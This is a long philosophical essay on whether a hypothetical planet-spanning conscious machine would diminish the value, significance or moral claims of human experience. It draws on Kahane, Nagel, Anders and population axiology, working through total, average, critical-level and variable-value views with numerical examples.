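# Does a vastly larger machine consciousness diminish the value of human experience?

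## What the question asks

A planetary mind is a hypothetical conscious machine that spans the Earth and is far larger than any human mind. "Conscious" means that the system has subjective experience, so there is something it is like to be that system. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which attempts to weigh the evidence for consciousness in AI systems, defines the word the same way. No planetary mind exists, but imagining one isolates the question of whether the value of human experience depends on nothing surpassing humans in conscious experience, the very thing that seems to give their lives value.

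A human mind occupies one body in one place, lasts about eighty years if things go well, and is often at odds with itself, as when someone sets an alarm for six and then switches it off. A planetary machine mind would take in events on every continent at once and need not age. If it were as unified as supposed, it would not undo its own plans. Human experience can seem to matter very little by comparison. People have long had a similar feeling under the night sky, although the stars, unlike the machine, do not think. The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Our Cosmic Insignificance* (2013) that the size of the universe gives no good reason for that feeling.

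The idea of a mind on this scale is older than the electronic computer. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner attributed a soul to the Earth. Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937) imagined whole worlds waking into single minds. This required telepathy, individuals with a breadth of knowledge unknown on Earth, and social ties as close-knit as the parts of a nervous system. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947), the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described a layer of thinking substance growing over the planet. He called it the noosphere, from the Greek for mind, and saw radio, television and the early electronic computers as helping to build its brain. In a passage from his 2012 book *Consciousness*, quoted in The Marginalian's *How Consciousness Evolved and Why a Planetary “Übermind” Is Inevitable*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch foresees a "planetary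 Übermind" of billions of people and their computers, which could spread to other planets if humanity avoids nuclear war and environmental collapse.

In these accounts the larger mind is made up of smaller ones, whether human beings or, in Stapledon's novel, the inhabitants of other worlds. Teilhard stresses that thought in a brain arises from fibres that do not think, whereas every part of his collective brain already thinks for itself. A planetary machine mind would not include people, at least at first. This makes the worry more serious, because people could not claim a share in what the greater mind is, as they could if they belonged to it.

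### What "diminished" could mean

The claim that such a mind would diminish human experience can mean several things, and people can easily switch between them without noticing.

The question could be whether human experience would have less value. Philosophers distinguish a thing's value as a means from its final value, which it has for its own sake. A banknote is valuable for what it buys, while relief from a toothache is good even if it leads to nothing else. Intrinsic value is final value that depends only on what the thing itself is like, but some final value also depends on the thing's surroundings. Kahane gives the example of the remains of a shattered antique statue, which are more precious if few others like them exist, so finding more could lower their value without changing the remains themselves. The distinction matters because the mere existence of a vastly larger machine mind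 would change the surroundings of human life but not the life itself.

Human experience might also keep all its value but lose significance, which in Kahane's sense is how much attention a thing deserves given everything else of value in view. A stain on a suit is worth some annoyance on an ordinary morning. Someone who frets about it just after witnessing a terrible accident has got something wrong, even though the stain is as much of a nuisance as before. Significance also depends on the standpoint. A school play may deserve no mention in a history of the century and still deserve the full attention of the performers' parents for the evening. Similarly, a planetary mind could make human concerns less significant from an impartial standpoint without making them less significant from the standpoint of the people who have them. A wider view does not always reduce significance, however. Stapledon,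 writing in March 1937 with Europe in danger of war, suggested that a background of stars might "increase, not lessen" the significance of the human crisis. His suggestion is coherent, though it is more a hope than an argument.

A person has a claim when others owe her something, such as a share of the food or a turn with the doctor. Her well-being and her moral status both affect how strong that claim is. Well-being is how good a life is for the one who lives it. A bad back makes a woman's life worse for her even if her work and family never suffer for it. Moral status is the standing of a being whose interests count for its own sake. A driver who dents a parked car wrongs the owner, not the car, but if he runs over a dog, the dog's pain counts even if nobody owns it.

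A planetary mind could weaken human claims through either its capacity for well-being or its moral status. If it got far more well-being than any human could from the same amount of electricity, a rule that sends resources wherever they produce the most well-being would favour the machine, even while counting each unit of human well-being at full weight. Some philosophers also hold that moral status comes in degrees. If the planetary mind had more of it than a person, human interests might count for less even where the amounts of well-being at stake were equal.

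These readings can give different answers about the same experience. If a planetary mind existed, a toothache might be just as bad, deserve less of an impartial observer's attention, and still give the sufferer as strong a claim to the dentist's help as before.

So far we have assumed that human experience stays the same and questioned only its standing. But a planetary mind might also change, absorb or end human experience, and that would be a loss whether or not the two are compared. Teilhard imagines a reader raising a version of this objection by asking what becomes of "our personal being" inside so grand a machine. He answers that union heightens it, as happens in a team or between two lovers. But people must join in sympathy, he says, because when they only mesh like gears, their activities become mechanical or cancel out. His examples are small groups that people usually choose and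 can usually leave. He extends the claim to the whole planet mostly by asking why the same law should not hold on a vast scale, which is thin support for so large a conclusion.

Assessing the danger of absorption or extinction also requires a different kind of evidence. Observing a planetary mind's behaviour could in principle show whether it would crowd out human life, but not whether a toothache matters less because a greater mind exists.

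### Size, unity and integration

The word "larger" also has more than one meaning here. The imagined planetary mind exceeds a human one in size, unity and integration, and an argument that relies on one of these may fail for the others.

Size can mean the amount of hardware, the area the hardware covers or the amount of experience. It is an open question whether these increase together.

Integration is the degree to which the parts of a system act on one another, so that the whole can't be split without loss. A watch sawn in half no longer tells the time, but dividing a pile of bricks only makes two smaller piles. Integrated information theory, a scientific theory of consciousness, uses a number called Φ (phi) as a measure of both integration and consciousness.

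Unity means that experiences or aims belong together in one subject. A woman at a concert sees the bow move and hears the note as parts of a single experience. If a deaf man and a blind man sit beside her, the first sees the bow and the second hears the note, but neither man does both. Aims can lack unity even in one person, such as a smoker who wants to quit but also wants a cigarette.

The older writers had already noticed that size, unity and well-being need not go together. Teilhard thought that the world's machines were forming one gigantic network around the Earth, yet he granted that no distinct centre of superhuman consciousness had appeared, nothing that stood to human thought as the "I" stands to the cells of the brain. The network he described was vast and fairly integrated, but it was not a single mind. In Stapledon's novel, worlds that have achieved a communal mind sometimes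 go insane, or break down when telepathy overwhelms them with the misery of the galaxy.

Present-day computing resembles Teilhard's network more than it resembles the supposed mind. Nobody has shown any AI system to be conscious. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the cautious conclusion that current systems do not appear to be conscious. It also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median chance of 1 percent that a system with subjective experience existed in 2024. Many programs do not become one subject simply by cooperating. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) describes how a model, a scheduler, a database and a cloud service can produce one coherent conversation, and how people then refer to them with a single pronoun, as if they were one agent.

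### Eight billion people and one planetary mind

Suppose 8 billion people each have a lifetime well-being of 50, on a scale where 0 is a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. One planetary mind then comes into existence, with a hundred times the total well-being of all those people.

| | Number | Lifetime well-being of each | Total | Share of all well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
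| Humans | 8 × 10⁹ | 50 | 4 × 10¹¹ | about 1% |
| Planetary mind | 1 | 4 × 10¹³ | 4 × 10¹³ | about 99% |

When the planetary mind arrives in this example, each human still has a well-being of 50, and together they still have 4 × 10¹¹. Only their share of the total well-being changes, from 100% to about 1%.

The figures are illustrative. Nobody has measured a life at 50, real lives differ enormously, and the sum leaves out every other animal. The figure for the planetary mind equals the well-being of 800 billion human lives. If a human life lasts eighty years, a mind that gained well-being only at the human rate would need 64 trillion years to reach that total, which is more than four thousand times the present age of the universe. Long life therefore cannot be the main source of its well-being. The planetary mind would have to get vastly more out of each year, through more intense experience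 or far more experience at once, and there is reason to doubt whether either idea still makes sense at such multiples.

Philosophers also dispute whether and how well-being can be compared across such different minds. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a forecast for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Derek Shiller (2026) notes that theories of welfare may imply conflicting conclusions about the same future. A digital mind might lack many conscious experiences but have strong desires, and philosophers disagree about whether such desires would be enough to support strong claims about its welfare. That difficulty doesn't arise for the planetary mind, which is conscious by supposition, but others remain. Someone who thinks well-being consists in pleasure and someone who thinks it consists in getting what one wants could give estimates of the planetary mind's well-being that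 differ by many orders of magnitude.

Even the table's count of 1 for the planetary mind is a stipulation. Shiller notes that one model on one cluster of chips might provide the conversation of a hundred different virtual friends, and it is hard to say how many individuals that makes. If the planetary mind were counted as many individuals, the comparison would be between two populations.

Researchers still make comparisons of this sort. Shiller reports that Caviola and Saad asked experts how many years after the first digital mind the welfare capacity of all digital minds together would match that of a thousand, a million, a billion and a trillion humans. Their question is about many minds at a given time, while the example is about one mind over a lifetime, but 800 billion human lives is near the top of their range. Experts' willingness to answer such a question does not show that there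 is a common scale. Kahane, whose notion of importance requires comparisons of overall value, calls them "difficult, and often quite imprecise" but sees no great conceptual obstacle to making them. If that is too optimistic for a mind this unlike a human one, any argument that adds the two totals together fails at its first step. The view that human experience keeps its intrinsic value would be unaffected, because it does not depend on the 4 × 10¹³ figure.

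## A universe with greater minds in it: value and importance

When the planetary mind joins the 8 billion people, human well-being stays at 4 × 10¹¹, but its share of the total drops to about 1%. Anyone who thinks this makes human experience worth less has to explain how a smaller share could lower its value. Kahane asks the same of people who feel insignificant because the universe is so large. Most of his argument also applies to a machine, but one part counts against human importance, because the planetary mind, unlike the stars, has a great many experiences.

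### Pain in a small universe and a large one

Kahane starts with pain. If pain is bad only because of how it feels, the same ache is equally bad in Gulliver and in a Lilliputian, and in a tiny universe and an infinite one, because the surroundings don't change the feeling.

Kahane concedes that final value could in principle depend on any fact, including the size of the universe. But he replies that the clearest examples, such as the badness of pain and the moral significance of persons, are cases of intrinsic value, and that even for the others it is unclear why size should matter. People build huge monuments because large things impress them, but few would prefer an immense dung heap to a diamond.

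This argument still holds if greater minds exist. A woman who breaks her wrist would be in just as much pain if a planetary machine mind were having pleasant experiences nearby. Anyone who thinks her pain would then be less bad has to hold that its badness was never intrinsic and always depended partly on how much other experience there was. Some theories about the value of whole populations do make a life's contribution to the world's value depend on who else exists, but even these theories don't imply that she would feel less pain.

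### Alone or in company

According to Kahane, the vastness of the universe seems to lower human value because people mistake a loss of significance for a loss of value. An event becomes less significant as the wider view takes in more lives that compete with it for attention. A tragic accident may fill pages of the Didcot Gazette, earn a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and go unmentioned in a history of England, because Oxfordshire contains many more lives than Didcot, and England many more again. Widening the view from the Earth to the universe adds, as far as anyone knows, only rock, gas and empty space, so human events wouldn't drop out of a history of the universe for the same reason. Similarly, a person crying out in agony competes for attention in a room full of other sufferers, but not when alone, however large the room is.

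Kahane concludes that if humanity is alone, it is immensely significant. Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, a later paper, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. How important a thing is within a domain depends on how much difference it makes to the overall intrinsic value there, compared with other things in the domain.
2. So importance on the cosmic scale depends on the difference a thing makes to the value of the whole universe.
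3. If only one thing in the universe has intrinsic value, the value of the universe just is the value of that thing, which therefore makes the greatest possible difference.
4. Life on Earth has intrinsic value.
5. So if nothing outside the Earth has intrinsic value, life on Earth is important on the cosmic scale.

Kahane calls the first step the Value Impact view. A domain can be a career, a country or the cosmos.

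Something can be important in this sense simply because little else has value. The philosopher David Benatar objects that toads would be cosmically impressive too, and Kahane agrees that a toad is astonishing if the rest of the universe is lifeless. Benatar also objects that having the most value is different from having a lot of it. The bowhead whale may live longer than any other animal, but its life is still short by cosmic standards. Kahane replies that his argument concerns importance, which is comparative, and not the amount of value. This reply is sound. It implies that something can be supremely important while having little value, but also that something can have a great deal of value and still be unimportant.

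Kahane thinks human significance is massively diluted if many other intelligent species exist, and more so if their achievements outshine ours. A God of infinite value would dilute it further. Kahane thinks humanity would be insignificant if God exists, whereas many people assume it is insignificant if God does not. Humans would matter less than Satan, and their value would be negligible beside that of a perfect being.

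The planetary mind would have a similar effect on a finite scale. Humanity would still have about 1% of the total well-being, whereas any finite amount is 0% of an infinite total. But the planetary mind would make humanity less important in the history of the Earth as well as in the universe, while distant aliens would affect only its importance in the universe.

A planetary mind would also undermine two famous consolations for human smallness. Pascal called man a reed, the weakest thing in nature, but a thinking reed, nobler than a universe that could crush him without knowing it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote that he felt no humility before the heavens, because stars cannot "think or love". But a planetary mind that crushed us might know it was doing so, and Ramsey could not have said it was unable to think. Pascal and Ramsey still gave a good reason for valuing people, because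 thinking and loving do not become worthless when something else can do them too.

### What a share of 1% measures

Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, turns Kahane's idea into a formula:

significance of an event = value of the event ÷ value of everything in the universe

In a universe where the torture of one child is the only thing of moral concern, that torture has a significance of 1. If ten thousand children suffer in the same way, the torture of each has a significance of 1/10,000. By this formula, adding the planetary mind reduces humanity's significance from 1 to just under 0.01, and a single person's from one 8-billionth to one 808-billionth.

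Kahane thinks that individuals are already insignificant on the scale of the Earth because there are billions of other people. The world's population has grown about eightfold since 1800, so if lives had stayed equally good, each person's significance would have shrunk to an eighth of what it was. Yet nobody concluded, as the population grew, that a person's pain had become less bad.

The formula also works badly when some of the value is negative. Suppose the planetary mind suffers, with a lifetime well-being of −3.9 × 10¹¹. The total is then 10¹⁰, and humanity's share is 4,000%. If the planetary mind's well-being is −4 × 10¹¹, the total is zero and the share is undefined. Ignoring the minus signs would make humanity's share about half in both cases, but it would no longer measure what humans contribute to how well the world is going.

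Danaher thinks the drop to 1/10,000 makes sense because the other children compete for attention. It does make sense as a way to divide limited attention, but a passer-by who could free one of the ten thousand would have as much reason to free her as if she were the only one. Limited attention also doesn't fully explain the drop, as the example of the stain on the suit showed. Kahane also cites Walt Whitman, who spent a week with wounded soldiers and wrote to his mother that nothing "we call trouble" seemed worth talking about. Whitman meant ordinary troubles, and he would hardly have told a disfigured soldier that his wounds were nothing because many others were wounded too.

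On the Value Impact view, the difference a thing makes can also be measured by what would be missing if it had never existed. If humans built the planetary mind, the result is very different from that of Danaher's formula. Without humanity, neither the human well-being nor the machine's would exist, so the difference humanity makes rises about a hundredfold, to 4.04 × 10¹³. Humanity can therefore have a smaller share of the world's value and still be more important than before. Building a greater mind could even be the most important thing humanity ever did. Most of that importance would come from its consequences, as with Franz Ferdinand's death, which Kahane considers bad in itself but historically important almost entirely because of what followed. This may not console a person who hoped that her own life would count for its own sake.

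Hughes (2017), in *Do we matter in the cosmos?*, doubts that the feeling of insignificance has much to do with value. The well-known expressions of it dwell on how small and brief human life is, and never mention other civilisations. Hughes feels just as unimportant when he imagines a barren universe as when he imagines one full of life, and if anything more so. He thinks people are troubled instead by their lack of causal power. Kahane replies that a device that could change the orbits of lifeless planets in distant galaxies would give its owners enormous causal power, and would be amusing to play with, but would not give them any importance worth having.

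A planetary mind could have either value or power without the other. One such mind might have vast well-being but spend its existence dreaming and control nothing. Another might have hardly any well-being but run every court, market and power station. By Kahane's measure, the first would be far more important than humanity, but most people would probably mind the second more, as Hughes's account predicts.

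Hughes consoles his readers by pointing out that power is only a means, and that friendship, knowledge and art don't depend on controlling a "largely irrelevant Universe". But the manager would also control the Earth, where people have their friendships and make their art. It could do them great harm by using its power, but not just by being a greater mind.

### Other points of view

The philosopher Bernard Williams would have rejected any such ranking. He equated cosmic significance with objective value, which things have whether or not anyone values them, and denied that a world without God contains any. He concluded that human activities can have or lack significance only from a human point of view. Hughes compares asking what matters to the cosmos with asking what matters to a pile of rocks.

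Kahane thinks Williams confuses the source of value with the range of things being considered. Even if all value comes from human concerns, people can still ask how things compare when everything is included. For example, they can call a prehistoric mammal's agony bad even though no human was there to care about it.

Unlike a pile of rocks, a planetary mind would have its own point of view, from which human activities might look trivial. But however much it took in, it could be wrong about what matters. Kahane notes that people often obsess over trivial things, and a planetary mind that never thought about human beings might be overlooking something important.

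Serving a greater mind's purpose might not make human life meaningful. Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, imagines people learning that breeders developed the human race as food for other creatures. Human lives would then have a purpose for those creatures, but it is not clear how this would make them meaningful to the people living them. The purposes of larger beings are also open to the same doubts as human ones, since a person can step back from the progress of science or the glory of God and wonder what it is for, just as she can with her career.

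Nagel thinks life is absurd because people can step back from their lives and yet go on taking them seriously. He argues that being small or short-lived doesn't make life absurd, since a life that is absurd at seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever. The life of a planetary mind that could reflect on itself and still had projects would be absurd for the same reason as a human's. A person with a headache still has reason enough to take an aspirin without any larger purpose.

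Landau (2013), in *Standards, Perspectives, and the Meaning of Life*, distinguishes how broadly people view a life from how much they demand of it. Someone can consider her life against the whole of space and time and still judge it by a modest standard, such as relieving three people's hunger or pain for ten years. She will see that she affects very little of the cosmos, but she need not demand more. Likewise, a planetary mind's achievements show what a mind of that kind can do, but they do not set a minimum standard for human lives.

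Landau's lower standard for a valuable life is not arbitrary, because ten years without hunger are good for the three people who have them, even if a machine elsewhere is feeding three billion. Religious belief provides a partial test of his view. Landau's opponent Joshua Seachris observes that many theists see human life in the context of all time and space and still find it meaningful, because they believe in God. They already believe in an infinitely greater mind. The test is only partial because the God they believe in usually cares about them, and a planetary mind might not.

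### The value of being rare

Kahane thinks greater minds could reduce one kind of human value. In his 2013 paper, he applies the example of the antique statue to humanity itself. If humanity is alone, its rarity adds to its final value, and arguably adds more the larger and emptier the universe is, but much of this extra value is lost if humanity is not alone.

How much the planetary mind would reduce the rarity of human minds depends on what we count. If we count intelligent individuals on Earth, the number would rise from 8 billion to 8 billion and one, which hardly makes a human being less rare. If we count kinds of mind with at least human intelligence, the number would rise from one to two, though humans would still be the only minds of their kind.

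Rarity also probably does not make people more valuable in the way it does statues. If it did, every birth would slightly lower the value of everyone already alive, and a plague that killed half of humanity would raise the value of the survivors, which seems wrong.

Some of Kahane's other work suggests a better account of what rarity does. In *Anybody Out There?*, a 2016 blog post, Kahane imagines that Elizabethan drama had several other authors as great as Shakespeare. Losing an early copy of *Hamlet* would then matter less, although the play would be no less wonderful. In this example, rarity affects how important it is to preserve the play without changing the play's value. In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane denies that a thing's value depends on what else of value exists, though he sets aside in a footnote the question of final value that depends on surroundings. He has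 not withdrawn the claim about rarity, but his argument about importance doesn't need it.

If rarity works as it does in the *Hamlet* example, a planetary mind would weaken one reason for preventing human extinction, which is that intelligence on Earth would end with humanity. The other reasons would remain, including the suffering and death of the people alive at the time and the loss of everyone who could have lived later.

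### Ranks, love and understanding

A person could accept all this and still feel that a greater mind had made her life meaningless. Landau mentions a composer who thinks her life is meaningless because she is not as good as Mozart. Her music may be lovely, and she may have loved writing it, but she is judging her life by rank. A rank depends on who else is ranked, so a planetary mind that composed better than Mozart would push her further down even though her music was the same.

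People can protect some ranks by limiting them to humans. A car is faster than any sprinter, but sprinters still compete to be the fastest human. Chess players kept their world championship after computers surpassed them. The ranks in real danger are the unrestricted ones, such as being the greatest composer of all or the most intelligent being on the planet. Few individuals have such a rank to lose, but humanity as a whole does.

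Being first is also a matter of rank. Kahane suggests that even a footnote to a footnote to Plato means more if thousands of other civilisations haven't already covered the same ground. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem and then learns that the planetary mind had already proved it. She has lost what she worked for if she only wanted to be first, but not if she wanted to understand why the theorem is true, because the machine's understanding doesn't replace hers. Most mathematicians probably want some of both.

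Love and enjoyment don't depend on rank. A father who enjoys bathing his small daughter isn't competing with a being that feels a million times as much pleasure. His love for her doesn't depend on her being the best child available, so the existence of a more impressive mind gives him no reason to love her less.

Usefulness is harder to classify. A village doctor may take satisfaction in being needed by her patients, which doesn't require her to be the best doctor in the world, only that nobody else would do the job as well. If the planetary mind cured everyone faster than she could, her patients would gain and she would lose something real. But that loss would come from what the machine did, and a planetary mind that dreamed and never treated a patient would leave her practice as it was. The father could suffer a similar loss if his daughter came to prefer the machine's company to his, but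 a charming neighbour could cause the same loss.

### Promethean shame

Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German-Jewish critic of technology, called the feeling that machines have outdone their makers "Promethean shame", after the Titan who gave humans fire. He introduced the term in a 1956 book, published in English in 2025 as *The Obsolescence of the Human*. *Günther Anders*, a study of his thought, describes it as the shame people feel at the "embarrassingly high quality" of things they have made.

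Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) explains why people would be ashamed of their own success. People who take no part in designing or producing goods can't share any pride in them. They encounter the goods only as things to buy, see them as proof of their own inadequacy, and become ashamed that they were born and not manufactured. Political Theology's *on the soul and its discontents* adds that a person can feel this shame without another human or a god looking on, and that it reveals a wish to be repairable and replaceable like machines.

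The shame Anders described is poor evidence that a greater mind would make people worth less. He was writing about the machines of the 1950s, which presumably had no experiences and so did not reduce humanity's share of well-being. People can evidently feel outdone even when no greater mind exists.

People can also be wrong about their own worth in ordinary life. Landau points out that a life as valuable as Alan Turing's can seem meaningless to the person living it, while a drug pusher may find meaning in expanding his territory. A person with Promethean shame measures herself by standards that suit a product, such as whether she could be swapped for a spare. On Kahane's account of rarity, she would be less precious if she were easy to replace.

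Anders did not think the shame revealed the truth about human worth. Dawsey (2026) explains in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence* that Anders meant his book as a defence of human dignity. His wider concern was what he called the Promethean gap between what people can make and what they can imagine, feel or take responsibility for. They can build hydrogen bombs but can't adequately mourn the people the bombs would kill. The builders of a planetary mind might share this failing if they could not imagine what their machine would do. That would be a reason for them to be ashamed of their recklessness, but not of having human minds.

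Dawsey also criticises Anders for blaming machines and neglecting capitalism. Anders thought that industrial workers longed to overcome the limits of their bodies to meet the demands of production. A worker who can't keep up with an assembly line may well feel inadequate, and he has reason to worry if his wages depend on keeping up. But someone set the line's speed, and the worker's shame may reflect that decision more than his worth.

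## Adding one giant mind to the world's population

Axiologies are theories that rank whole worlds or populations as better or worse. On some of them, a life can be good for the person living it and still make the world worse. On the best-known axiologies, each person in the running example has a well-being of 50 whether or not a planetary mind exists. But what each person adds to the value of a world with such a mind depends on the axiology.

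### Four formulas

Let w be an individual's lifetime well-being, Σ a sum over everyone who ever lives, and n the number of individuals. For now, suppose that the 8 billion people and the planetary mind are the only individuals who ever live.

On the total view, the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone in it, Σw. Each person adds 50 and humanity adds 4 × 10¹¹, whether or not the machine exists.

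On the average view, a world's value is its average welfare, Σw ÷ n. In a world of humans at 50, adding another person at 50 is neutral because it leaves the average unchanged. The planetary mind raises the average to about 5,050, so adding another person at 50 would lower it, though by less than a millionth of a point. A world containing only the planetary mind has an average of 4 × 10¹³. Adding one human would halve that figure, and adding 8 billion would reduce it to about 5,050. On the average view, a world with only the machine is therefore much better than one that also contains humans.

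On the critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its well-being w exceeds a fixed level c, so the world's value is Σ(w − c). A person with a well-being of 50 adds 40 if c is 10 and subtracts 10 if c is 60, whether or not the machine exists.

Variable-value views, which Thomas Hurka introduced in 1983 and Yew-Kwang Ng discussed in 1989, fall between the total and average views. On these views, a population's value is (Σw ÷ n) × g(n), where g(n) rises with population size, but ever more slowly and never past a ceiling. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) illustrates such a ceiling with the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2. A convenient choice for g(n) is nK ÷ (n + K), which is close to n in a small population and never reaches K. The table sets K at 10 billion and c at 10.

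| View | One more person at 50, no planetary mind | One more person at 50, with the planetary mind | All 8 billion people joining the planetary mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | +50 | +50 | +4 × 10¹¹ |
| Average | 0 | about −0.0000006 | about −4 × 10¹³ |
| Critical-level | +40 | +40 | +3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Variable-value | about +15 | about −1,200 | about −1.8 × 10¹³ |

The rows use different scales, so only the signs and the comparisons within a row are meaningful. The variable-value row depends heavily on K. If K is above about 800 billion, the view is close enough to the total view that humanity improves the planetary mind's world.

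### Separability

The total and critical-level views are separable, which means that we can compare two populations while ignoring anyone whom the choice doesn't affect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines an axiology as separable if, for any populations X and Y and any population Z that exists either way, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. The average and variable-value views are not separable, which is why the planetary mind can turn a human's contribution from neutral or positive to negative without changing her life.

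The main reason to give up separability is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, a population of a trillion people at 0.5, whose lives are barely worth living, is better than one of 8 billion people at 50, because its total is 5 × 10¹¹ rather than 4 × 10¹¹. A positive critical level avoids this, but it can make adding one miserable life better than adding many lives worth living. With c at 10, adding a hundred people at 5 lowers the world's value by 500, while adding one person at −50 lowers it by only 60.

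The average view has the same defect once the planetary mind exists. Adding two people at 50 would lower the average more than adding one person at −50, because the two fall 10,000 short of the average combined, while the one falls 5,100 short. Someone who adopted the average view to avoid repugnant results would therefore have to prefer creating the person who suffers.

A bad result for the average view is not enough to refute it, since its rivals have bad results too. Greaves (2017), in *Population axiology*, surveys the main theories and finds serious objections to each. She also reports impossibility theorems, which prove that no axiology can satisfy certain sets of requirements, even though each requirement seems plausible.

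### Ancient Egypt and the next child

Parfit's best-known objection to the average view concerns people who died long ago. If the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, the average for all lives ever lived is higher, and a child born today is more likely to lower it. But Parfit writes that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children". Jeff McMahan had already raised the same objection in 1981, though he didn't use the Egyptian example.

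A planetary mind would be relevant in the same odd way. Suppose a couple want a child and expect her to have a life at welfare level 50. On the average view, they would need to know whether a machine somewhere had a wonderful life. If it did, having the child would make the world slightly worse, even if she and the machine never knew of each other.

Parfit separates this from a less absurd claim. He imagines Eve and Adam living wonderful lives as the only people ever. He finds it hard to believe that this would be better than a history in which a billion billion other people lived instead, all almost as well off. But he doesn't think the claim is absurd, since nobody in the larger history has a life quite as good as Eve's or Adam's. He does find it absurd to claim that it would be worse if the billion billion people lived *in addition* to Eve and Adam. He calls adding people in this way Mere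 Addition, meaning that the extra people have lives worth living, affect nobody else, and their existence involves no social injustice.

Another of his cases resembles the world that contains only the planetary mind. A disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can make just enough of the antidote for France. The French are the best-off people in the world, but they would be slightly worse off without foreign art and technology. On the average view, the future in which only the French survive is still better, because the billions of other people would have been worse off than the French.

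The numbers are even more lopsided for the planetary mind. Suppose it enjoyed human company so much that its well-being doubled. The average in the shared world would be about 10,050, far below the 4 × 10¹³ of the machine alone. People would have to make the machine about 8 billion times better off for their existence to be better on the average view.

The average view does not necessarily imply that we should kill anyone. If the average covers all lives ever lived, the dead still count. If early deaths cut every human's lifetime well-being from 50 to 25, the average would fall from about 5,050 to about 5,025. But some people hold that only the average among those who live after we act matters. Parfit objects that we could then improve the outcome by killing all but the best-off, which would mean killing every human if a planetary mind existed.

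### What defenders of the average can say

One answer is to accept the result. Parfit notes that some people think Eve and Adam alone would be better than millions of people living slightly less well. But anyone who accepts the result about the couple in Lisbon must also believe that Mere Addition makes things worse, which is much harder to accept.

Another is to count only lives in our causal future, the part of the world that our actions could still influence. An average utilitarian could then ignore ancient Egypt. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the appealing idea that we should make the world as a whole better, and that it leads to pointless conflicts. In one of their examples, two average utilitarians choose one after the other, each counting only lives in her own causal future. They end up with a person at welfare −1, although both would have preferred a person at 0. In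 any case, the restriction wouldn't exclude a planetary mind, because it would share the Earth with us and our actions could still affect it.

Kalle Grill proposes adding up the averages of separate generations, or of the people born in each year. The well-being of ancient Egyptians then affects only the averages for their own time. But Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, object that being born at the same time doesn't make one life relevant to another. They ask whether parents should avoid conceiving in a year when cicadas hatch, so that their well-off child raises the average of a smaller group by more. The planetary mind makes this problem worse. If it came into existence in the same year as a hundred million people, each with a well-being of 50, the average for that year would be about 400,050. Another child with a well-being of 50 would lower the sum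 of averages if she were born that December, but not if she were born the next January. Grill also suggests averaging over thirty years, but then the parents would have to wait longer for the next period to begin.

On Grill's view, even a change that harms everyone can count as an improvement. Tarsney and colleagues imagine three people, two born in the first period with welfare levels of 21 and 31, and one born in the second with 11. The averages for the two periods are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If the person at 21 is instead born in the second period and all three people are worse off by 1, the averages become 30 and 15, which add up to 45.

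A more promising defence is that some people's well-being does matter when we evaluate outcomes for others. Tarsney and colleagues allow that inequality might matter between people who trade with each other or belong to the same political community. A couple might reasonably hesitate to have a child who would be far worse off than everyone she lived among. The planetary mind's well-being might matter in the same way if it ran the city's courts and employed its residents, but if it only dreamed, its well-being would be as irrelevant to them as a pharaoh's. This is a sensible reason to reject full separability, but it doesn't support averaging over everyone.

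### One huge subject or many small ones

Tarsney and Thomas show that the choice between separable and non-separable views may matter less in practice than it seems to. They call the individuals who exist whatever we choose the background population. They prove that, when the background is large enough, the average view ranks our options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level set at the background's average well-being. The same holds for variable-value views. An equation in their proof makes the reason easy to see. If c is the average well-being of the background, then

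change in the average = sum of (w − c) for the newcomers ÷ (number of newcomers + number in the background)

The numerator is the critical-level formula. When the background population is huge, the denominator is almost the same whichever newcomers we add, so the numerator determines the ranking.

"Large" here refers to the number of subjects in the background. Each subject counts as one, however much well-being it has, so the result may not apply to a background of one planetary mind.

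A single background subject is enough when the choice is between adding some people and adding nobody, because only the numerator determines whether the change is positive or negative. With the planetary mind alone in the background, c is 4 × 10¹³, and any human falls below that.

The average view and a critical-level view can disagree about choices between groups of different sizes. Suppose the options are to add 8 billion people at 50, or 8 billion and one people at 51. The second option looks better, and the average view favors it because the overall average would be about 5,051 rather than 5,050. But on a critical-level view with c at 4 × 10¹³, the extra person lowers the total by nearly 4 × 10¹³, while the extra point for everyone else raises it by only 8 × 10⁹, so the first option wins. One huge mind can set the critical level, but by Tarsney and Thomas's formula, the background would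 need about 1.6 million planetary minds before the average view had to rank these options the same way as the critical-level view.

The real background population, however, also includes animals that lived in the past. Tarsney and Thomas estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs, assuming that 10¹¹ wild mammals were alive at any time and a tenth of them died each year for 66 million years. Most were small and many died young, so their average well-being was probably close to zero and may have been negative. If it was exactly zero, adding all of them to the running example lowers the average from 5,050 to about 0.00006. A person with a well-being of 50 is then far above average, so her birth improves the world even with the planetary mind in it. The machine would need about 825,000 times the well-being it has in the example to reverse this.

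Some philosophers would count a mouse as less than one subject. Tarsney and Thomas calculate that even when animals are weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, the background population is equivalent to about 10¹³ humans. The average would then be about 4, and a machine about twelve and a half times better off than supposed would raise it above 50. The same weighting might count the planetary mind as many subjects, which would change the result again.

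A defender of the average view who worries about the planetary mind can therefore take comfort in the enormous number of mice that have already lived. But this makes the value of a birth depend on the mammals of the Palaeocene, and Parfit thought it absurd that it should depend on ancient Egypt. It also weakens the reason for holding the average view. When a vast background population has average welfare near zero, adding enough lives barely worth living would be better than adding a smaller number of excellent ones, so a version of the Repugnant Conclusion returns.

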